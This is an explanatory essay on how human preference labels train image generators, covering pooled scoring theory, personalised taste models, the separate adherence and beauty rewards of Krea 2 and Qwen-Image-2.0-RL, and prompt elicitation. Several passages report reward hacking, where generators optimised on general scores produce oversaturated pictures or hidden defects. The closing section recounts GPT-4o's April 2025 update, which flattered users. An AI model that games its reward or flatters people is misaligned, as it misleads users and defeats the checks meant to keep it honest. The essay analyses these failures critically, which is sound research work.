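A portrait gets a single preference score for both the shampoo advertiser and the novelist. How far that score is from each person's preference depends on how much their tastes differ and how training combines their choices. Training can combine those choices badly even if everyone chooses honestly.

### When the worse image wins

Suppose 70% of users mildly prefer a polished image to a plain one, with a utility gap of 1. (Utility is a number for how much a person values an image.) The other 30% strongly prefer the plain image, with a gap of 5. If each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, the polished image's share of the choices is

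0.7 × sigmoid(1) + 0.3 × sigmoid(−5) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 ≈ 0.514

while its average advantage in utility is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8

The polished image wins 51% of comparisons, although the plain one is better by 0.8 on average. A score fitted to the pooled choices rates the polished image slightly higher, and a generator trained hard enough on that score would produce the polished image for everybody.

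The strength of the minority's preference does have some effect on the win rate. If it were as mild as the majority's, the polished image would win 59% of the time. But people with a gap of 5 already choose the plain image in 99.3% of comparisons, so a stronger preference could barely change their choices. Doubling their gap to 10 would make the plain image better by 2.3 on average across both groups, and the polished one would still win 51.2% of the time.

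If each person gives only one anonymous comparison, no training method can distinguish this population from one in which everybody finds the two images almost equally good. Giving each group its own favourite would avoid the problem and raise average utility by 1.5 compared with giving everyone the polished image.

The example relies on the theory's assumption that consistent choices mean strong feelings. This is questionable, since someone may pick the sharper of two slide backgrounds every time and hardly care which one they get.

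### Pooling as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what pooled training does with any number of options. They call anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the score "hidden context". The identity of the person choosing is one example. They proved that, with enough comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks the options by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

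Borda count of A = average, over the other options B, of P(A preferred to B)

This differs from majority rule. Suppose 60% of people rank a polished image first, a plain one second and a blurred one last, while 40% rank the plain image first, the blurred one second and the polished one last. The polished image wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The plain image wins 40% against the polished one and 100% against the blurred one, an average of 70%. The pooled score therefore ranks the plain image first, although most people prefer the polished one. Without the blurred image, the polished one would rank first. An image's rank can thus depend on which other images the researchers showed. In Pick-a-Pic, the pairs aren't random draws because the favourite stays on screen, so the theorem describes that dataset only loosely.

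Pooling people's choices ranks options by their average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. This assumption may be roughly true of four similar pictures of a breakfast table, but it fails for an image that most people quite like and a few can't stand.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings can do better, because a score fitted to them by least squares converges on the average utility. In their example, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grant out, which greatly harms the few who need it. Averaging ratings would keep the grant in. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to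 the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous, and a rater who knows that ratings are averaged has a reason to exaggerate.

### How far the result can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures a trained model's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the model's average utility. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and higher values are worse. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a constant c sets how reliably people choose the option they value more.

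The two-image example fits this scheme with c = 5. The majority value the polished image at 0.2 and the plain one at 0, while the minority value the polished image at 0 and the plain one at 1. The average values are 0.14 for the polished image and 0.30 for the plain one, so choosing the polished image gives a distortion of 0.30/0.14, or about 2.1.

Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

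(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

when there are many options. At c = 5 this is about 2.5. If people choose their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time, c is 4.6 and the limit is 2.3, which the team considers quite reasonable for a worst case.

An existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of outputs that no other mixture would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, can do worse. For large c, their worst case is at least about twice as bad even when the generator can move freely away from the starting model. When the generator has to stay close to that model, distortion can grow exponentially with c if people mostly compared options that the restricted generator hardly ever produces.

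These results come from populations constructed to cause problems, so they don't show how far real image generators fall short. Nash learning would still favor the polished image over the plain one in the example, because the polished image wins the only comparison.

A system that has some information about its users can do better by giving them different outputs. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and kept other ratings to measure the result. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08 when the choice of coffee could depend on group membership, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one answer for everybody. They also proved that if group membership reveals nothing about taste, the worst case is as bad as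 before.

### Fifteen opinions on each image

Whether this matters for pictures depends on how much people's tastes differ, which most preference datasets can't show. If only one person rates an image and the rating is low, the image may be poor, or the person may have unusual taste, rate harshly, or have chosen the rating by mistake.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) presents the PAMELA dataset, published in April 2026. It contains about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images made by Flux 2 and Nano Banana, from art to fashion and food photography. Fifteen people rated each image, so random errors are nearly four times (√15) smaller in an image's average than in a single rating. Researchers can subtract this average from one person's rating to see how far that person departs from the others.

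The difference between a person's rating and the average still mixes taste with noise, but each person rated about 365 images on average, so patterns can emerge. Someone who repeatedly rates dark photographs above the average probably likes them, while a difference that fits no pattern may be noise. To separate taste from noise completely, the team would have had to ask people to rate the same image twice, and the paper reports no such test.

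Raters saw one image at a time and moved a slider between "bad" and "excellent", considering how beautiful the image was, how much they liked it and how drawn to it they felt. The team formed pairs afterwards by checking which of two images the same person had rated higher. A pair can therefore compare a portrait with a plate of food, and even the smallest difference on the slider counts as a preference. The raters had no use for the images, so their ratings measure taste but not whether an image matches what a user intended.

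### A gain of two points

Maerten and colleagues trained a network to predict each person's ratings. It receives the image, the prompt, a description of the image, the rater's demographic details and a list of numbers that it learns for each rater. A new person has no such list, so the program takes 15 images the person has rated, finds the five training raters whose favourites look most similar, and blends those raters' lists.

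For 27 new people, the personal model ordered 66.3% of image pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, a general score.

Even those two may not come from personalisation. Maerten and colleagues trained their model on the same kind of ratings as the test, whereas they used HPSv3 without further training. They also tried 11 combinations of how many example images and how many similar raters to use. The 66.3% is the best of these results on the test users, and three of the combinations did slightly worse than HPSv3. The strongest evidence comes from a test across PAMELA and two older datasets of rated photographs and paintings. Removing the personal list of numbers raised accuracy for new people from 70.6% to 71.9%, but lowered it for people in the training data from 73.1% to 71.2%. The list helps with raters the model was trained on, but borrowing it from similar raters seems to make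 predictions for new people less accurate.

A small gain would be natural if people mostly agreed. But the models often get shared taste wrong too. When Maerten and colleagues used average ratings instead of individual ones, their model got 68.0% of pairs right and HPSv3 got 67.7%. So some of the errors on individual ratings probably have nothing to do with individual taste.

Near-ties explain many of the others. When the team left out pairs rated less than about one step apart on the five-point scale, their model's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. HPSv3 also improved, and the gap between the two widened only slightly. A general score can apparently predict many of a person's clear preferences, perhaps because people tend to share them.

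The harder test used pairs on which people disagreed. A single score for everyone should get about half of these right. The personal model got 55.2% for new people and 61.4% for people in its training data. So differences in taste are real and partly predictable, but 15 ratings don't reveal much about them. With 20 or 25 ratings, accuracy for new people fell to about 65%, possibly because the method can only represent a new person as a blend of the 156 people it was trained on.

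Personal weights helped more on Pick-a-Pic, where Bai and colleagues found a gain of about 7.5 points. The gain was at least 5.5 points even for users with only 11 to 20 training pairs. This comparison is cleaner because the same model made the predictions with and without personal weights. But if a user spent an evening looking for better sunsets, weights that favour sunsets would also predict that evening's held-out choices. Some of the 7.5 points may therefore reflect what users were looking for at the time rather than their general taste.

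With language models, the benefit of personal training over pooled training was also small. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which. They most often picked the first reply of the model tuned to their own past ratings (31.8% of the time), followed by one tuned on everybody's ratings (28.5%) and the untuned model (22.0%). After full conversations, the personal model led the pooled one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People's judgments were also noisy. They rated and ranked the four conversations in the same session, but ranked their highest-rated conversation first only 68.8% of the time.

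### Do people prefer pictures made for their taste?

Maerten and colleagues then used the personal model to improve pictures. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, and Flux 2 drew each one. The program started the next round from the highest-scoring variation, repeating this up to five times. Six people from the training data compared the results for 18 prompts. They saw pictures optimised for themselves, for the other five and for two general scores, as well as the picture from the original prompt.

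| Picture optimised for | Score on an Elo scale |
|---|---|
| the viewer's own taste | 1065 |
| another participant's taste | 1038 |
| nothing (original prompt) | 1016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |
| Q-Align, a general quality score | 922 |

By the Elo formula, people would choose the picture made for them over the original about 57% of the time, and over one made for somebody else about 54% of the time. Pictures made for somebody else still scored 22 points above the original, compared with 49 for pictures made for the person judging, so nearly half of the improvement was not personal. The remaining 27 points are direct evidence that tailoring to taste works, though only for six people whose ratings the model had already learned from.

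Optimising the prompt for the general scores produced worse pictures than leaving it alone. This looks like ordinary reward hacking, and Maerten and colleagues describe the results as generic and oversaturated. It is also a reason not to rely too much on the two-point gap in accuracy, since two scores can order existing pictures almost equally well and still lead a generator to very different new ones.

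### Two ways to build taste into the generator

In *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) changed the generator itself. Their method, PPD, feeds four of a user's past comparisons from Pick-a-Pic, each with its prompt, to a model that reads text and images, and uses that model's internal state as a numerical profile of the user. The team added layers to the generator Stable Cascade that take in this profile alongside the prompt, and trained them with the Diffusion-DPO loss. Because the profile is an input, one generator serves all users, and opposite labels from Arthur and Beth no longer have to cancel out.

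Dang and colleagues first checked that the generator responds to the profile by replacing the users with three automatic scores, counting the image each score rated higher as the preferred one. After training, a single generator could favour any of the three scores on request. Its images averaged 5.92 on the aesthetic score when it was asked to favour that score, compared with 5.33 before training and 6.42 for a generator trained on that score alone.

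Bai and colleagues leave the generator unchanged in their method, PAT, published in October 2026. A vision-language model marked which of about 512 attributes, such as styles and palettes, were present in each of 50,000 images. A second network compressed these marks into the 50 visual dimensions. A user's score for an image is then

personal score = w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + … + w₅₀ × d₅₀

where each d is the image's score on one dimension and each w is the user's weight for it. The weights come from the Bradley-Terry loss on that user's own choices. Each weight is the sum of a value shared by all users and a personal adjustment, and the fitting penalises large adjustments. Someone with few recorded choices therefore stays close to the average. To make a picture, the program adjusts the starting noise over 30 steps to raise the personal score, much as ReNO does with a general one.

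| Method | What it adjusts | Comparison with the unmodified generator | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maerten and colleagues | the prompt | about 57% wins | six users |
| Dang and colleagues | layers added to the generator | 78% wins for new users | GPT-4o |
| Bai and colleagues | the starting noise | 63.0% wins | GPT-5.5 |

The percentages aren't comparable because the generators and judges differ. When Bai and colleagues rebuilt PPD on Stable Diffusion 3.5, it had a win rate of 58.5%, compared with 55.7% for just adding a written profile to the prompt.

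PPD's 78% came against a generator with no preference training, so it also includes any gain that ordinary preference training would have produced. Bai and colleagues have better evidence that their gain comes from personalization. Their pictures won between 45% and 52% of comparisons on four general measures, including PickScore and CLIP score, so they hadn't simply become better for everyone.

The weak point of both studies is the judge, a language model that received some of a user's past choices and decided which picture that user would prefer. The users themselves did not see the pictures. Dang and colleagues report that their judge matched users' real choices 83% of the time, but they had it judge each pair in both orders and dropped the pairs where its answer changed, which probably removed many of the difficult ones.

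Kirk and colleagues tested simulated judges against the people they were meant to represent. GPT-4o read each person's profile and the four conversations, and picked that person's favourite 40.1% of the time, where chance is 25%. Its overall ranking of the models matched the people's, except that it swapped the personal model and the pooled one. A simulated judge may therefore be good at detecting that tuning helps but poor at detecting whether personal tuning helps more than pooled tuning. The image judges had the advantage of seeing actual choices rather than a description of the person, but only the users could confirm their judgments.

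### Taste is not today's request

The main objection to all three methods is that a lasting taste differs from the intent behind one prompt. A designer who loves warm, saturated colours may need a grey street scene for a book cover. A personal score would still favour warmer images, and if it had learned the designer's taste well, it would favour them more strongly than a general score would.

In the prompt experiments, one original prompt asks for raw concrete walls with houseplants and "the contrast of cold gray stone and vibrant life". For one user, two separate runs both moved the plants to a misty, mystical forest with warm light. For another, both runs produced a city street with vibrant colours. The language model had instructions to keep the prompt's content unchanged, but participants only had to say which picture they preferred, so they could choose a prettier picture of the wrong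 place.

What a user asked for in the past can also be mistaken for their taste. In one example from Dang and colleagues, the written profile lists wood grain, large windows and distinctive front grilles as common features of a user's preferred images. The user had presumably been requesting pictures of cars, but the new prompt was for a needle-felted palm tree. Dang and colleagues found that adding such profiles to the prompt often made the generator neglect the original request. Their own method follows the prompt better in the examples they show, but it picks the four past comparisons at random, regardless of the new request.

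Defenders can reply that a profile only has to fill in what the prompt leaves open. Someone who types "city scene" gets a default either way, and their own past choices are a better guide to it than a stranger's. This is a good reply for short, casual prompts if explicit instructions take priority. Dang and colleagues suggest choosing past comparisons more actively, which could mean using the designer's earlier book covers and ignoring their holiday cards. They also randomly omitted the profile during training, so their generator can work without one, and a user could switch it off.

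None of the three studies tested whether people's choices change with the purpose of a picture. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to choose images for a wall at home and for a client's brochure. If weights learned from one set of choices predicted both sets equally well, taste would be a fair substitute for intent.

### Narrower pictures and recognisable users

A profile can also narrow what a person sees. It learns from past choices and steers new pictures towards them, so the user's next choices come from a smaller range. Guo and colleagues worried that a universal aesthetic would train everybody's taste in one direction, and a personal profile could do the same to each user separately. Maerten and colleagues count it as a strength that repeated runs led to the same elements for each user, because it shows that the score is stable. For a user who wants to be surprised,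 though, getting the same elements again, such as a misty forest, is a drawback.

On the other hand, a general score narrows the range for everyone, whereas personal profiles at least preserve differences between people. Tastes may also be steadier than the objection assumes. Of the people who returned for Kirk and colleagues' study, 92% agreed that what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Those statements were about chatbots, though, and people with stable general preferences may still want something different on a given day. Nobody has followed users of a personalised image generator for long enough to see whether their choices narrow.

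Profiles also raise a privacy problem. Dang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 300 users from profiles made from four comparisons. The right user was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. They present this as proof that the profile is informative, but it also means that a few choices can greatly narrow down who someone is. The prompts may have made many users easier to identify, since a person who always asks for cars is easy to spot. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that histories and learned weights may reveal sensitive information, and that personalisation may reinforce biased preferences.

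Some of the intrusion seems unnecessary. PAMELA's model uses details such as age, gender and nationality, but leaving them out lowered accuracy for new people by only 0.3 points across the three datasets. Kirk and colleagues' participants, on average, rated methods that use people's stated preferences or ratings 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

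## Krea 2 and Qwen-Image-2.0-RL: scoring prompt adherence apart from taste

In June 2026, Krea and the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba described image generators trained with separate scores for prompt adherence and beauty. A profile of a designer's taste doesn't help if the designer asks for a grey street and the generator draws a sunny one. People with different tastes can often agree on whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for.

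### Four judgments on each pair

Scoring prompt adherence separately from taste goes back at least to MPS, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score, which was one of the scores in the tests with blurred pictures and attractive faces. To train it, Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected judgments on 918,315 pairs of images (*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, 2024). Three raters judged each pair on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. In one of the team's examples, the more beautiful picture gets the boats on a river wrong, a difference that would be lost if a single label recorded only which picture won.

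Raters scored each image from 1 to 5 on each quality, but the team recorded only which image in a pair scored higher or whether the two tied. Two excellent images rated 5 and 4 therefore produced the same label as two bad images rated 2 and 1.

MPS can score an image on any of the four qualities. It represents each one with a short list of words, such as "light", "color" and "clarity" for aesthetics, and hides the parts of the prompt that have little to do with those words. The table shows how often MPS and some older scores predicted the raters' choices.

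| Score | Overall | Aesthetics | Match with prompt | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 63.7% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 62.9% | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| ImageReward | 67.5% | 74.8% | 75.3% | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| MPS | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

CLIP score, which uses no preference labels, predicted judgments of how well images matched their prompts almost as well as MPS did. PickScore was the best of the older scores at predicting the overall choice but mediocre on each separate quality, as expected of a score that learned a mixture of qualities. Even MPS was about ten points less accurate on the overall choice than on the separate qualities, which may be because raters weigh the qualities differently or because the overall choices are noisier.

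The separate labels hardly improved predictions of the overall choice. A version of the network that didn't hide any words reached 74.1% on overall quality, but only 58.8% on detail. But asking four questions lets a developer tell why an image won.

### A deliberately narrow taste

In July 2025 Krea and Black Forest Labs, the company behind the Flux generators, released FLUX.1 Krea. Its developers argued that preference training should treat taste and correctness differently. Legible text, sound anatomy and prompt adherence can be judged right or wrong, so more labels from more people help. They thought that pooling different people's labels on aesthetics does harm. If one person loves fashion photography and another minimalist drawings, a model could learn either taste from that person's labels, but a model trained on both sets would satisfy neither.

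The theory of pooled choices partly supports them, since pooling can favour an image that nobody ranks last over one that most people rank first. But pooling doesn't always produce a compromise. When people's choices split 60:40, training hard on them makes the model almost always produce what the majority prefers.

According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, Krea's team used its own narrow set of preference labels because public sets often introduced symmetrical layouts, soft textures and bland compositions. The release announcement, BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, calls the model "opinionated" and says it overcomes the oversaturated "AI look". It also reports that people preferred the model to earlier open ones and rated it about equal to a closed Flux model, but gives no figures.

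If that is right, a model trained on a few people's taste can still please a general audience. Krea's model also did best of the Flux models when Guo and colleagues asked for unattractive pictures. Neither result isolates the effect of the narrow labels, because the model also started from a different version of Flux. A user who dislikes Krea's taste is served no better by this model than by one trained on averaged preferences, and has to find another.

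### A checklist for each prompt

For Krea 2, Lee and colleagues first trained the generator on preference pairs, most of them synthetic. They then used only choices made by people at the company who knew the model's strengths and quirks (the method, STPO, is their variant of DPO). The last stage was reinforcement learning similar to Flow-GRPO, with four rewards:

- an aesthetic score, learned from the preference data
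- prompt adherence
- legible text
- freedom from structural defects

Lee and colleagues call aesthetic rewards "inherently subjective", whereas a program can check a picture's content against what the user wrote. Their adherence reward does this with a rubric, a list of checkable requirements drawn from the prompt. They don't print one, but the prompt from ImageReward's rating guide, "a little girl sitting in front of a sewing machine", might give these questions:

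1. Is there a girl?
2. Is she a young child?
3. Is there a sewing machine?
4. Is the girl sitting?
5. Is she in front of the machine?

A picture that shows the girl at the machine but gives her a malformed hand passes all five and scores 1. A flawless picture of a seated girl with no machine passes three and scores 0.6. ImageReward's guide would probably have led raters to prefer the second picture, and the label wouldn't have shown that the machine was missing. With separate rewards, the malformed hand lowers the defect score and the missing machine lowers the adherence score.

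Other developers have published more details. In *Lens* (2026), a vision-language model scores each requirement 1 or 0. The judge in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* can also answer "irrelevant", which would suit question 5 when there is no machine. Leaving that question out of the count would raise the second picture's score from 0.6 to 0.75, so checklist scores also depend on how the scoring is set up. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a system that writes the checklist before any picture exists and uses it for every picture in the group. It also gives more weight to the requirements that matter most for the prompt.

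A checklist should handle requests for unattractive pictures better than HPSv3 did. If the prompt asks for a skier lost in heavy blur, the checklist includes the question "Is the picture heavily blurred?", and a sharp image fails it. Feng (2025), in *RubricRL*, adds that developers can see which requirement an image failed, which a single learned score does not show.

But the checklist covers only what the user wrote. For "city scene" it might contain one question, whether the picture shows a city. Arthur's skyline and Beth's landscaped streets both pass, so they get the same adherence reward, and the aesthetic score determines which ranks higher. The developer's idea of beauty therefore matters most for short prompts, where the user's intent is least clear. Krea may have added to this imbalance by giving less priority to training prompts whose pictures all scored about the same, since the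 generator learned little from them.

Checklists can also miss unwanted additions. A checklist written in advance for a black building on a purple hill is unlikely to include "Is the hill free of people?", although a generator trained on human preferences may well put somebody there. Developers can add rules for particular cases, as *WeLM-Image* does by penalising any visible text when a prompt is labelled as incompatible with text. But for each rule, they have to guess what users want but don't mention.

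The model that scores the images can also be wrong. When Lee and colleagues optimised the generator only for aesthetics and prompt adherence, it could learn to make pictures that looked right at first glance but had extra fingers or distorted lettering. General vision-language models often missed these faults, so the team trained a separate model to detect them.

### Filling in what the user left out

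Krea 2 also has a prompt expander, a language model that fills in what a request leaves unstated. The image generator learned from long, detailed captions, but users tend to type short prompts, so the expander rewrites each short prompt as a long one. To train it, Lee and colleagues had another language model turn long captions into short requests like those a user might type. The expander then learned to produce the long caption from the short request.

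In a second stage, the generator made pictures from the expanded prompts, and the expander learned from the pictures' scores. Some rewards measured picture quality, and others measured how faithful the expanded prompt was to the original. If the expander added clearly unrequested or unacceptable content, the program could withhold the whole reward, however good the picture looked. The training prompts included requests that had gone wrong before, from sources such as bug reports and the company's internal downvotes.

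A faithful expansion can still miss the user's intent. "A city of glass towers under a hazy orange sky" contradicts nothing in "city scene", but Beth didn't want it. Most of what an expander adds is probably not what the user had in mind, since a language model could guess few of the hidden details in tests by Pranav M R and colleagues. The additions are harmless when the user doesn't care, and often welcome when the user wants ideas.

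The expander can serve both Arthur and Beth if it varies what it adds. Rewards for good-looking pictures worked against this, because the expander could score well by always using one safe style. Lee and colleagues therefore added a diversity reward, which uses a neural network to measure how much the pictures for one prompt differ. When they tried phasing this reward out, variety collapsed once its weight became too small, so they kept it throughout training.

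Suppose the generator shows four pictures at a time. If half of its cities are skylines and half are green, Beth has a 94% chance of getting at least one green city (1 − 0.5⁴). If a house style makes 95% of them skylines and 5% green, her chance is 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). Variety can therefore help her even if the developer doesn't know what she wants. However, the diversity reward measures visual difference, so four skylines in different colours might score well without helping her.

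### Three rewards and their weights

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* that a stunning image that ignores the prompt "is a failed generation", so their alignment reward judges adherence without regard to beauty. A vision-language model first checks the objects and their number, then attributes such as colour, then positions, then actions and poses. A picture that fails on the objects gets a low score however well it does on the rest.

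A second reward covers aesthetics. The third is for portraits and covers skin, hair and anatomy, but it is also designed to favor attractive faces. Xu, Gao and colleagues say it captures standards of human beauty that a general aesthetic score can't adequately address. Mannering and colleagues treated attractiveness as a bias in preference scores, but here it is a stated goal. That goal suits the shampoo advertiser, but the portrait reward may conflict with the novelist's prompt for a tired detective.

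The team standardises each reward within its group of pictures, as Flow-GRPO does, and then takes a weighted sum:

advantage = w₁ × (R₁ − mean₁)/sd₁ + w₂ × (R₂ − mean₂)/sd₂ + w₃ × (R₃ − mean₃)/sd₃

Standardising the scores stops a reward from dominating just because its numbers are larger, but it also removes information about how much each difference matters. Suppose four pictures answer the sewing-machine prompt, and only alignment and aesthetics count, with equal weight. Three pictures show the machine and score 5 for alignment, while the fourth omits it and scores 2. For aesthetics, the first three score 3.0 and the fourth 3.1. The fourth picture's standardised scores are −1.73 for alignment and +1.73 for aesthetics, so its 0.1-point advantage in aesthetics fully offsets the missing machine. If aesthetics had slightly more weight, training would favour the picture without the machine.

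The weights therefore matter a lot. Xu, Gao and colleagues set them by category, weighting the portrait reward more heavily for portrait prompts and alignment more heavily for typography prompts. This is more flexible than a single preference score, but users would want different weights for a passport photo than for a perfume advertisement, even though both are portraits.

Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), from another Alibaba unit and Southeast University, point out in *PortraitAes* that the same blur or lighting can spoil an identity photo and improve an artistic one. Their system assigns a portrait to one of nine purposes, such as commercial or narrative, and each purpose has its own weights for six qualities. Suppose a blurred but emotionally moving portrait scores 2 for image quality and 5 for emotion. If only those two qualities counted, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give it 2.9 overall,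 and reversing the weights would give it 4.1.

But the system infers the purpose from the picture itself, so it could treat a blurred picture that the user needed for an identity card as art and score it well. Only the person who wanted the picture can correct that error. The experts who wrote the rules also still chose which qualities matter for each purpose.

A separated reward can also leave out something users ask for. When the Qwen team trained without guidance, the technique that strengthens a prompt's influence, the rewards rose steadily while the model lost its ability to draw particular styles and celebrities. Style isn't among the alignment reward's four listed priorities, which may be why the loss didn't show in the scores. The team instead kept guidance on while generating the training pictures. Lee and colleagues left it off throughout this stage and reported quick improvement,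 so the effect may depend on the model.

### Ratings against comparisons

Xu, Gao and colleagues on the Qwen team also tested whether to collect pairwise labels at all. They trained one reward model on human choices between two images, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and another on pointwise ratings from 1 to 5. The second model assigns a probability to each rating and outputs the weighted average, so 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 gives 4.4. When they trained the generator with each reward model, they report that the pointwise one led to better pictures, with finer texture and fewer artifacts. They used pointwise ratings for all their vision-language reward models.

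The evidence is example pictures for three prompts: an autumn hillside, a lighthouse and a doctor. It doesn't include how often people preferred one version's pictures, and a difference in three examples could be due to chance or to how the examples were chosen.

Xu, Gao and colleagues say that the comparison isolates the effect of the training method, because both datasets cover aesthetics and texture and use images from the same pool of generators. But the datasets differed in other ways. The prompts for the pointwise set came from high-quality portrait photographs, and its raters scored quality and fidelity but not prompt adherence. Raters of the pairs had to give priority to prompt adherence, then structural defects, then texture, and finally aesthetic appeal. A generator trained on the pointwise set could easily make prettier pictures for that reason alone. The team replies that good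 generators usually get the content right, which leaves texture and beauty to decide most pairs, but this only reduces the problem.

They explain the result by saying that a rating records how good an image is, while a choice records only which image is better. That is true of the labels, but training discards much of the extra information. Four good pictures rated 4.2, 4.4, 4.4 and 4.6 produce the same advantages as four poor ones rated 1.2, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.6, because the program subtracts each group's mean. Ratings might still be preferable if they help the reward model learn more reliable differences, but the experiment doesn't test that.

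Other developers combine comparisons with individual scores. *WeLM-Image* describes comparing each image with several opponents, then training a pointwise model to reproduce the results. This is meant to keep the reliability of comparisons while allowing the model to score new images individually. Xie and colleagues found that, on a set of portraits of similar quality, a model trained to match reference ratings reached a correlation of 0.789 with them. Adding a reward for ordering pairs of portraits correctly raised this to 0.829. Both rewards used the same reference ratings, most of which came from a language model following experts' rules, so the result shows that comparisons help in training, but doesn't show that people should give comparisons instead of ratings.

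A fair test would have the same people rate and compare the same images, using the same prompts and instructions. It would then train one generator on the ratings and another on the comparisons, and have other people choose blindly between their pictures.

### What 78 Elo points show

In a public arena where users choose between two unlabelled pictures, Qwen-Image-2.0's rating rose from 1115 to 1193 after the whole training process. By the Elo formula, a 78-point lead means winning about 61% of comparisons.

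This is good evidence that voters like the new pictures better, although they would still choose the old model's picture about 39 times in 100. Ratings rose in all eight categories, most in 3D modelling (93 points) and photorealism (91), so more attractive faces are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

The gain doesn't show how much the separate alignment reward contributed, because each arena vote is a single pairwise label that mixes adherence with beauty. Qwen-Image-Bench gives some indication, since it scores the two separately, using a model trained on professional artists' labels. Alignment with the prompt rose from 57.6 to 59.3 out of 100, about as much as aesthetics (57.1 to 58.7) but less than realism, which rose by 4.3 points, and creative generation, which rose by 6.7.

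### Asking the user

A generator can also find out what a user left unsaid by asking. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen and colleagues built a system that asks about one visual feature at a time and shows a picture for each possible answer. It chooses the question with the highest

value = importance × uncertainty

where uncertainty is the entropy of the likely answers, −Σ p log₂ p. If a language model thinks that "city scene" is equally likely to mean skyscrapers or parks, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If it is 90% sure that the user wants daylight, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits. When both features matter equally, the system asks about skyscrapers or parks first.

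The pictures start from the same random noise, and their prompts differ in only one feature. This makes the user's choice much easier to interpret than an ordinary pairwise label, because the varied feature is known. The generator may still change other things in the picture.

Wen and colleagues tested the system with 128 people, who each had their own idea for something like a logo or a poster. Half used the system and half wrote and revised prompts themselves, for up to 15 minutes. Those who used the system rated how well the process and its pictures met their intentions at 21.8 out of 28, compared with 18.2 for those who wrote their own prompts. There was no significant difference in workload. Users called 53% of the system's questions useful, and some wanted to skip questions or go back.

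Some of the benefit may have come from the long, detailed prompt that the system wrote at the end, which the other group did not have. A test with simulated users suggests that the questions matter more. On professional design tasks, the picture's similarity to the intended one was 0.47 with the original prompt, 0.51 after automatic rewriting and 0.61 after the system asked questions. A prompt expander may therefore not help much when the user has something definite in mind.

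The quality of the questions matters. Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 people describe target photographs to two versions of the same assistant. The version trained to ask useful questions got closer to the photographs after an average of 2.8 answers per picture, compared with 4.9 for the untrained version. Its questions were longer, but people finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. An earlier system, in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024), also shows its assumptions in an editable diagram, so users can correct a wrong guess without waiting to be asked about it. At least 90% of participants found such help useful.

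A system could combine asking the user with checking the image. If Beth picks the picture with parks, the system can add "Is there greenery around the buildings?" to the checklist, and a beautiful skyline without greenery would then fail that check. The checklist still wouldn't show how much beauty she would give up for greenery, but the system could ask her to choose between a plainer green city and a more beautiful one with fewer trees.

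## GPT-4o's flattery: the same method in language models

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. As on the Pick-a-Pic app, the person judging also wrote the prompt and knows what it was for. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on these marks when it updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

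### The April 2025 update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models on several rewards with different weights. These rewards reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written guidelines (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as praising a bad plan or agreeing with a mistake.

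OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave each reward, but an invented example shows how a useful signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer gets 0.6 from the main reward and 0.5 from the thumbs reward, and a flattering answer gets 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward makes up 30% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.57 to 0.52. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.60 to 0.55.

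A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so pairwise comparisons didn't cause GPT-4o's flattery. The Qwen team preferred ratings to comparisons because ratings record how good an output is. But the thumbs-up ratings recorded how much people liked an answer, and someone who doesn't know that a plan is bad may well prefer an answer that praises it.

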